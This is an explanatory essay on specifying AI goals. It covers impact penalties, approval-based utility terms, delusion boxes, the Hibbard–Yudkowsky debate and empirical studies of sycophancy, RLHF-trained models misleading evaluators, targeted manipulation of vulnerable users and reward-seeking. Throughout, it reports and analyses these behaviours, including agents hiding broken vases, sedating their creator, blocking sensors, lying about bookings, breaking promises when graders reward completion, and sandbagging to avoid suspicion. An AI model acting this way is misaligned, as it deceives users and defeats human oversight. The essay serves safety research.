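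The philosopher Howard Nye finds a related problem in human ethics. Many people think that causing serious harm is much harder to justify than failing to prevent it, though not impossible. Nye argues that this view fails if ordinary actions are likely to have dramatic butterfly effects, since nobody can avoid such actions. An impact penalty has the same structure, because it discourages harm without forbidding it. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid Nye's conclusion by counting only effects that the AI can predict. The penalty then depends on the AI's own estimates, and they admit that they are not fully reassured about what would happen if the AI altered the part of itself that makes those estimates.

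### Large effects that people want

Some tasks have no low-impact version. A vaccine that ends an epidemic changes who lives, where people travel and perhaps who wins the next election. If the impact penalty's weight is low enough to allow these changes, it may also allow many other large ones.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to exempt a chosen effect. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message, such as a recipe for a vaccine, and penalise every other difference the AI makes. This blocks other routes to influence but does not make the recipe safe. They also suggest exempting a result that might have come about anyway, as with the AI that recommends a share. For an epidemic, the penalty would compare only worlds in which officials announce that it is over. But if the epidemic ended by itself in the baseline, nobody there built vaccine factories or gave millions of injections,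 so these still count as impact.

One proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Suppose people want to deflect an asteroid with a laser, and aiming it takes two coordinates. Alice calculates one and Bob calculates the other. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off, even if the other is almost certainly on. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give the correct coordinate and still have a low impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. Alice gains nothing by hiding something dangerous in her coordinate, because it has no effect in the worlds her objective counts.

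The method is harder to apply to a vaccine. Suppose Alice designs the active ingredient and Bob designs the particle that carries it into cells, and neither is any use alone. The best carrier may well depend on the ingredient, whereas neither of the laser's coordinates depends on the other. Developing a vaccine also takes trials, and trial results would show each AI that the other was on. Armstrong and Levinstein say their AIs' behaviour would then become undefined.

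Even if the work did divide neatly, the proposal would have another problem. Suppose the finished vaccine damages the heart. Alice's penalty counts only worlds in which nobody receives a working vaccine, so it doesn't include the heart damage, and neither does Bob's. The proposal removes the motive to design a harmful combination, but side effects are usually accidents, and neither AI has any reason to look for this one. The proposal therefore protects people much better against a scheming AI than against an incomplete objective.

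The laser also depends on two low impacts adding up to a large one, which can just as easily happen when nobody wants it. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to what other AIs do, which they call a patch for a particular issue.

### Harms that a correct baseline would miss

Even if designers knew exactly what would have happened without the agent, the penalty would still ignore harm that the agent merely allowed. If a vase is rolling towards the edge of a table, it breaks in the baseline too, so the penalty gives an agent standing next to it no reason to catch it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because the baseline is meant to filter out whatever the agent did not cause. An agent that had to prevent every loss would also prevent the ones people want, for example by taking sushi away from customers who are about to eat it.

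The penalty would also still treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. Suppose the agent clears a shelf and throws away a cracked vase. The creator may have been meaning to get rid of it for years, or it may have belonged to his mother. The penalty is the same in both cases because the change to the workshop is the same. The agent would have to ask him whether he wanted to keep the vase.

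## "Do not upset your creator" as a term in the utility function

"Do not upset your creator" is a plain wish with no known author. It is attractive because it seems to cover every side effect. The creator would mind a broken vase, a locked door and a diary read in secret, so a single term could replace a list that nobody can finish. It would also give the agent a reason to find out whether its creator wanted the cracked vase.

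An agent can't follow the wish until designers turn it into a rule for scoring plans, and there are several ways to do that.

### Four readings

For each plan a, designers could have the agent minimise any of these quantities:

- On the sensor reading, it minimises P(S | a), where S means that some sign of the creator's displeasure reaches the agent's sensors.
- On the displeasure reading, it minimises P(D | a), where D means that the creator is in fact displeased at some point, whether or not he shows it.
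- On the informed reading, it minimises the probability that J(a) = 1. J(a) is 1 if the creator, as he is before the plan starts, would object on hearing the whole truth about it.
- On the reflective reading, it minimises the probability that J*(a) = 1. J*(a) is 1 if he would object after full reflection, with every relevant fact and unlimited time.

Approval therefore means the creator's expressed judgement under the sensor reading, their actual judgement under the displeasure reading, and their hypothetical judgement under the other two. The table gives invented figures for the workshop, where the clips are not urgent and trifles such as the noise of bending wire sometimes annoy the creator.

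| Plan | Chance of ten clips | Chance that displeasure reaches the sensors | Chance that he is displeased | Would he object if told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | No |
| Walk round the vase | 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.2% | No |
| Break the vase and leave the pieces | 0.99 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Break the vase and hide the pieces | 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Break the vase and block the sensors that pick up the creator | 0.99 | 0% | 90% | Yes |
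| Sedate the creator and break the vase | 0.995 | 0.05% | 0.05% | Yes |

On the sensor reading, the best plan is to block the sensors. The creator will probably be furious, but the agent will receive no sign of it. On the displeasure reading, the best plan in the table is to sedate the creator. A fatal dose would work even better, because he could become upset after waking from sedation. Both readings reward concealment. Once the vase is broken, even by accident, hiding the pieces cuts the chance of trouble from 90% to 0.5%.

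The informed reading rules out every plan that breaks the vase, because the creator would object to the hiding and the sedative as well as to the breakage. S and D depend partly on the plan's effects, so the agent can lower their probabilities by interfering with the creator or with its own sensors. But J(a) is the creator's judgment before the plan has affected him, so the agent can improve it only by choosing a different plan. This protection depends on using his judgment from beforehand, because a sedated creator might not object to anything.

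The informed reading is hard to apply. Nobody can listen to the whole truth about a plan whose effects last for years, so somebody has to select what to tell the creator, and the selection can change his answer. If the agent asks him directly, its choice of words may amount to manipulation, which is hard to define. He also can't object to a consequence the agent failed to foresee.

The reflective reading has no column because nobody could fill it in. After years of thought, the creator might decide that the vase never mattered, or that he should not have wanted paperclips. Thinking for that long might also change what he cares about, and designers would need a way to tell whether his judgement had become wiser or had only drifted. In a less demanding version, he would consider only the agent's evidence. To judge whether the agent should open a cupboard that may contain loose glass, he would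 need to know only how likely the glass is to be there. This version is close to the informed reading.

### Agents that control their own inputs

Blocking the sensors is a simple case of a more general problem. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined very powerful learning agents with access to a "delusion box", a program that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent writes the program, so it can choose what it observes.

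They considered four agents. One maximises a reward signal, one pursues a goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its observations, and one tries to learn as much as possible about the world. They argued that only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use of the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself.

Suppose the reward maximiser receives rewards between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one.

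1. Programming the box to report a reward of 1 is worth at least P.
2. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. This generously assumes a perfect reward if no box exists.
3. Using the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 on average will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Being better at pleasing the creator can delay the switch to the box but doesn't prevent it.

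Such an agent might still be harmful afterwards. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. They argued that, in a simplified case, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it keeps its perfect reward only while its program stays intact. An agent that had blocked out its creator's complaints would still have a reason to stop him from switching it off.

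One remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. Hibbard explains in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that such a model is based on both the agent's actions and its observations. An agent that has blocked its microphone can therefore take into account that silence is not evidence of the creator's mood. The model has to be accurate, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

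This remedy shifts the agent's target from the sensor reading to the reading of its creator's displeasure. The agent no longer gains by deceiving itself, but it can still gain by deceiving or drugging the creator.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had himself proposed a reward with this weakness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for intelligent machines would always be ambiguous, so designers should give the machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then permanently build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when people were unhappy. He already warned against maximising average happiness,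 because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins could satisfy this reward. He added that the design would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers his message in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. In a draft chapter three years later, Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a human face.

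Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two images apart is easy, but deciding which of them counts as a smile is hard. If the training examples are smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the examples as well as a rule that doesn't. People prefer the second rule because of what they value, and the examples don't contain that information.

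Hibbard's reply is adequate if the problem is a crude recogniser, since designers could add pictures, dolls and statues to the training examples. It is weaker if the AI searches for whatever the recogniser scores highest, because the search can go far beyond any examples the designers thought of. The AI's own intelligence doesn't help, because in the 2001 design the built-in recogniser determines the reward. The AI could know that a molecular face is not a person and still gain by making one.

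Yudkowsky also raised an objection that holds even if the recogniser makes no mistakes. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles.

By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes his 2004 revision, in which the machine keeps learning what happiness is, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces this learning. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could then mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

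In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake, which was that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this admission made the argument about smiley faces moot. The conceded error is more serious because it would remain even if the AI recognised human satisfaction perfectly.

His new design has present people judge future outcomes. Let v(t, z) be the rating, from 0 to 1, that a person would give to a future z using the values they hold at time t. The earlier design in effect maximised v(future, z), and the new one maximises v(now, z). Suppose the creator would now give 0.8 to a future in which the vase is intact and 0.1 to one in which he is sedated and the vase is broken, but would give the second future 0.95 once sedated. Of these two futures, the earlier design would choose the one with sedation, rated 0.95 against 0.8,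 and the new design would choose the one with the intact vase, rated 0.8 against 0.1.

To get these ratings, a first AI that takes no actions in the world builds a model of it, including a model of each person. A second AI then lets each modelled person explore a simulation of the future and asks for a rating. Hibbard thought machines could learn enough about people to do this. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI*, he argued that people are already good at learning what others value.

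The design comes close to the informed reading, but it doesn't guarantee that people learn the whole truth, because the modelled person sees and hears only a short period at the end of the future he is rating. If the agent had broken the vase and replaced it with a cheap copy, he could walk through the workshop without noticing, so the agent could still benefit from concealment. Hibbard did not claim to have ruled out every unintended behaviour, but he argued that the agent would not cause human extinction because every sane person would give that outcome almost the lowest possible rating.

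### Combining approval with a task

An agent that cares only about not upsetting its creator has no reason to make paperclips. Designers can combine approval with the task through a weighted sum, absolute priority, a cap or a threshold. The comparison of these methods uses the displeasure reading and assumes at first that the workshop contains no sedative.

With a weighted sum, the agent maximises the chance of making ten clips minus w times the chance of displeasure. Walking round the vase scores 0.98 − 0.002w, and breaking it and hiding the pieces scores 0.99 − 0.005w. The agent walks round only if w is above about 3.3, which means upsetting the creator has to count more than three times as much as making all ten clips. At any smaller positive weight, it breaks the vase and hides the pieces. Above 980, it does nothing.

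Researchers already train AIs on sums of this kind. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described adding a reward for the outcome of a task to a reward for how sensible each step looks to people. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes learning a penalty for side effects from human feedback.

Absolute priority puts one objective entirely ahead of the other. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward and then maximise a second without giving up any of the first. If approval comes first, the workshop agent does nothing, because that carries a 0.1% chance of displeasure instead of 0.2%, and no number of clips can make up the difference. If the task comes first, approval only breaks the tie between plans with a 0.99 chance of success, and the agent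 hides the pieces.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) says that such orderings are appropriate only when people can't trade one objective off against another, and suggests keeping an AI inside a closed test environment as a possible top priority. A creator's mood is a poor choice for top priority, since people accept small risks of annoyance all the time. Designers can loosen the ordering by allowing some slack, which *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains as how far an objective may fall below its best possible value. If the lowest achievable chance of displeasure is 0.1%, a slack of 0.2 percentage points lets the agent accept up to 0.3%, so it walks round the vase. A slack of 0.5 points lets it accept up to 0.6%, so it hides the pieces.

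A cap limits how much approval can add to the score. Suppose the creator's mood runs from 0 to 10, where 5 means content. Flattery raises it to 10 nine times in ten and lowers it to 2 when he sees through it, for an average of 9.2. Honest work leaves him at 5. An agent without a cap would flatter him. With a cap at 5, flattery scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 on average, so the agent works honestly. But it still has an incentive to make as certain as possible that he is content, as the capped clip maximiser did with its ten clips. Capping the penalty for displeasure would be worse. If the maximum penalty is 1 and breaking a vase incurs all of it, the agent loses nothing more by breaking the windows.

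With a threshold, the agent may do whatever is best for the task as long as the chance of upsetting the creator stays below a limit, say 1%. Hiding the pieces leaves a 0.5% chance of discovery, so that plan is acceptable, as is walking round the vase. The agent hides the pieces because that plan does better on the task (0.99 against 0.98). If it did the same in 100 separate jobs, each job would meet the limit, but the chance of at least one discovery would be 39%.

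A stricter limit doesn't solve this. At 0.3%, the agent can no longer use its first hiding place, but it could grind the pieces to dust and cut the chance of discovery to 0.15%. If the limit falls below 0.1%, an honest agent has no acceptable plan left. Even doing nothing would exceed the limit, because there is always some chance that a creator who is awake will be annoyed about something.

If the sedative is available again, sedating the creator gives the highest chance of ten clips and the lowest chance of displeasure. The agent therefore chooses it under the weighted sum with any positive weight, under a strict ranking whichever goal takes priority, and under any threshold the agent can meet. Capping the value of contentment doesn't change this.

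The informed reading gives much better results. Every plan that breaks the vase draws an objection, so a weight just above 0.015 is enough to make the agent walk round it. A threshold of 1% also works. Even absolute priority for approval works, because the creator objects neither to walking round nor to doing nothing, so the task decides between them. But if the agent thought the creator even 0.001 percentage points more likely to object to walking round than to doing nothing, it would do nothing again. In this example, the choice of reading matters more than the way of combining the terms.

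### Creators who disagree, change or die

If several people own the workshop, an agent that must never upset any of them has to obey every veto. If one owner objects to the noise and another to the lack of clips, no plan is acceptable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) therefore considers ways to combine people's ratings. Hibbard limits each rating to between 0 and 1 and compares this limit to "one person, one vote".

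Suppose three owners rate plan A 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all rate plan B 0.6. Plan A has the higher average, at 0.63, while plan B has the higher minimum. An agent meant to help whoever is worst off would compare the minimums, an idea Hibbard takes from the philosopher John Rawls. But if one owner rates every plan zero, the minimum is always zero and the agent can't choose between plans. Hibbard prefers to average a function of the ratings that rises steeply at first and then flattens. With square roots, plan A averages 0.74 and plan B 0.77, so the agent chooses B. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, calls this function a hack but sees no good theoretical alternative.

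Deaths create another problem, because if a dead owner drops out of the calculation, the agent can raise plan A's average from 0.63 to 0.9 by killing the owner who dislikes it. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a rating of zero. With a plain average, this gives an unhappy person little protection, because his death takes only 0.1 off the total, and the agent could regain that if the other two became slightly happier. With square roots, his death takes off 0.32, and the other two could add only 0.10 even if their ratings rose to 1. With the minimum, one natural death would hold the score at zero whatever the agent did.

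Hibbard also fixes the list of people in advance for each calculation, so the agent can't gain by creating people who are easy to please. But a permanent list of today's people and their values would become outdated, as if the prejudices of past centuries still governed the world. He proposes that the AI periodically relearn people's values and that people already on the list decide whom to add. He admits that this also carries risks.

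*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when preferences change. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first, so the AI loses 100 points, but he then becomes a believer and each further exposure earns it 100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, exposing him is the better choice over any period longer than two steps. If it scores every moment by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he was already a believer when it learned those preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

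The informed reading has the same weakness, because it relies on the creator as he was before the plan and so may preserve his mistakes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. They find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is too risk-averse, in many settings so risk-averse that only inaction counts as optimal.

### Harms the creator accepts

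The creator's approval doesn't protect people he doesn't care about. Suppose the agent cleans its wire with acid and pours the waste into a neighbour's stream. If the creator knows all about it and doesn't mind, the plan is acceptable under the sensor, displeasure and informed readings. The reflective reading forbids it only if he would come to care about the neighbour after enough thought, and he might not.

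Hibbard imagines a company whose AI talks to almost everyone, and whose chief executive tells it to maximise profits. The AI avoids killing and stealing only when the legal consequences would reduce profits, so it does both if it can escape them. Adding a term for the chief executive's approval to the AI's utility function would prevent only the crimes the executive minded. Hibbard had written in 2012 that the key point was whether a powerful AI's utility function was democratic or served only a few people.

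Designers could add the neighbour to the list of people whose approval counts, but other people's gains could still outweigh his loss. Suppose the acid makes clips cheaper, which raises ten customers' ratings from 0.8 to 0.85, while the neighbour's rating falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The customers' gains total 0.5 and the neighbour's loss is 0.4, so a plain average favours polluting the stream. If the agent averages the square roots of the ratings instead, the gains total 0.28 and the loss is 0.39, so it leaves the stream alone. With twenty customers, the gains total 0.55 and the agent pollutes the stream. Neither method counts the fish or people who are not yet born.

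## What training on human approval has produced

Designs that put approval into an AI's utility function depend on designers being able to choose what the AI values. Developers cannot write a goal directly into current language models. They train a model by rewarding answers that people approve of, and this shapes whatever the model ends up pursuing. Approval here means an expressed judgement, such as a rating or a thumbs-up, usually from paid raters or users rather than the creator.

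A model trained with approval as its reward does not necessarily pursue approval as its goal. Suppose the creator of the workshop agent gives it a thumbs-up whenever it walks round the vase. The agent may come to care about keeping vases whole or about getting a thumbs-up, or it may only learn to turn left at that spot. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward mainly strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens its tendencies to recognise, seek and put away trash, but does not necessarily make the robot value the reward.

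While the creator is watching and wants vases whole, all three agents behave alike, so their good behaviour doesn't show which one he has. To find out, he would need a case in which the action that earns approval differs from the one that produces the result he wants. He could lead the agent to believe that breaking a vase will now earn the thumbs-up, although he still wants the vase whole. If the agent then breaks it, it was pursuing the thumbs-up. Asking the agent about its goal is a weaker test, because an agent that pursues approval will give whichever answer it predicts he will approve.

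### From ratings to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

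This process can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, the reward model will score that answer about 0.24 higher. A language model that only maximised this score would flatter every time, although in practice a KL penalty keeps it closer to the model it started from.

### Sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. If the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked.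 When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data to find out whether ratings were to blame. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and the researchers worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

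The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction that gave no reasons 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was also the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a similar reward model. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

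Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced two kinds. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings cannot be the whole cause.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training generally starts with imitation of example answers, before any ratings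 are used, so these results point more clearly to assistant training in general as the cause than to training on approval.

Sycophancy may be several distinct tendencies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the three were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. A remedy for one kind might therefore not affect the others. Researchers also measure different things under the name of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one benchmark that measures how soon a model changes its position under repeated pressure, and another that measures how much it flatters the user's self-image. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy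 Claims about Language Models*, counted five such definitions and objected that nobody had checked them against what people perceive as sycophantic.

### What agreement does to the people who receive it

Personal advice can't be checked against an answer key, so a model can flatter a user without making a factual mistake. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, compared 11 models' replies to requests for advice with human replies. On average, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The human replies came mainly from advice columnists and the writers of popular Reddit comments, who may be blunter than most people's friends. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was wrong in a quarrel. Readers had blamed the writer of every selected post, but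 the models cleared the writer in 51% of them.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more certain that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions just after one conversation, so the effect on whether people actually apologised is unknown.

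These participants sincerely liked replies that seem to have made their judgement worse. An agent that minimised its creator's actual displeasure would therefore have the same reason to flatter him as one that minimised only the signs of it.

### Persuading evaluators

When a trained model exploits a weakness in its reward model, people can still spot its bad answers and reject them, unless the answers fool people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who had the passage in front of them, got three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

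The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on a public website. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that students mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

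| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' checks. One faulty program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

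A later attempt to replicate part of the work casts doubt on how typical this training was. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, reports that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage. The language model was given only the opening, which lacked the answer to 86–88% of questions. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had little basis for scoring correctness.

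Fluri and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training against the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two settings.

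Wen replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. At least one commenter in the forum discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* was not persuaded. The critics have the stronger argument, since a developer who found that a reward model had no access to the text it was judging would treat that as a bug. The original result is still relevant to work that is too hard or too long for anyone to check. A reward for answers that look right may be the only reward available for such work, and the evaluators did approve more wrong answers. But the result is poor evidence that standard training on ratings usually has this effect.

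### Learning which users to flatter

A model has little information about most paid raters, so it can only learn what works on them on average, whereas users tell it about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

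In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds of training.

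The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting easy to exploit, with backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly. The result held even when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

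An invented example shows why training rewards this. Suppose a reply scores 1 if the user likes it and −1 if not. Giving everyone sensible advice scores 0.96 on average, and encouraging everyone scores −0.96. Telling the two groups apart and giving each the reply it likes scores 1. All the harm comes from gaining the last 0.04, which a developer satisfied with 0.95 would not have needed.

Such targeting is hard to catch. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the scores on those tests but did little to change the harmful behaviour. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them.

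Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They concede that one of the four was unrealistic. Cheng and colleagues have since supported the main assumption by finding that real people give higher ratings to a model that wrongly takes their side. Their experiments did not test whether a model would learn to identify the people most easily swayed.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

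In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

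Users' feedback influenced both the training of the update and the decision to release it. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

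A trial that measures whether users like a model cannot reveal that training has made it sycophantic. The testers' unease was useful because it did not depend on the users' ratings.

OpenAI's account is limited evidence because the company called it an early assessment, did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, and gave no figures for sycophancy before or after the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change might help with users who later regret what the chatbot encouraged, but it would do less for those who never find out that they were wrong.

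OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as a reason not to release a model. It is unclear how much newer training in general has reduced the problem. Cheng and colleagues studied models at a single point in 2025, and Yao and colleagues compared stages of training rather than successive releases, though they still found models giving way to objections in 2026. Some changes that users welcome may make sycophancy worse. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* study reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

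### Pleasing people and managing their judgement

The behaviour described so far could come from models that have learned agreeable habits without aiming to win approval. To look for such an aim, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used training because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

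Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from training that aimed at ability and included no safety training. Late in that training, the copy whose documents said the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, while the copy whose documents said the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Tests with harmless coding style choices showed a similar trend. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap changed much less, which suggests that the training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

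The creator could get this kind of evidence by changing the workshop agent's beliefs about broken vases. The result shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded, but not why the model wanted to satisfy the grader. It might have wanted that as an end in itself or as a way to avoid being changed. The grader was a program, so the result does not establish that models trained on people's ratings pursue people's approval. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training that these versions had not had.

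Other signs of deliberate effort are all harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When Williams and colleagues let their trained model reason in private, it often planned to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good, but a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its behaviour. They also mention research in which models, in very rare cases, went from sycophancy to interfering with their own reward.

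The evidence that models please people too much is much stronger than the evidence that they set out to manage people's judgement, because the first comes from released systems and real users, and the second mostly from simulated users, automated graders and unfinished models. But a model can cause harm without setting out to manage anyone's judgement. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved wrong answers whether or not the model was trying to fool them, because training had favoured wrong answers that people failed to catch.

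The difference matters most in situations training did not cover. If the workshop agent has only learned to agree with its creator, it will praise his plan for the shelves but have no particular reason to hide a broken vase. An agent that wants his approval has a reason to hide the vase the first time one breaks, even if nobody ever rewarded it for hiding anything.

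## The regress when approval can be manipulated

A creator who suspects his agent of managing his judgement has an obvious remedy, which is to stop counting approval that the agent won by manipulation. He then needs a way to recognise manipulation, and the search for one can lead to a regress:

1. The agent's score rises with its creator's approval.
2. Its actions can affect his approval by changing what he judges or by changing him.
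3. Changing him is sometimes cheaper than doing well.
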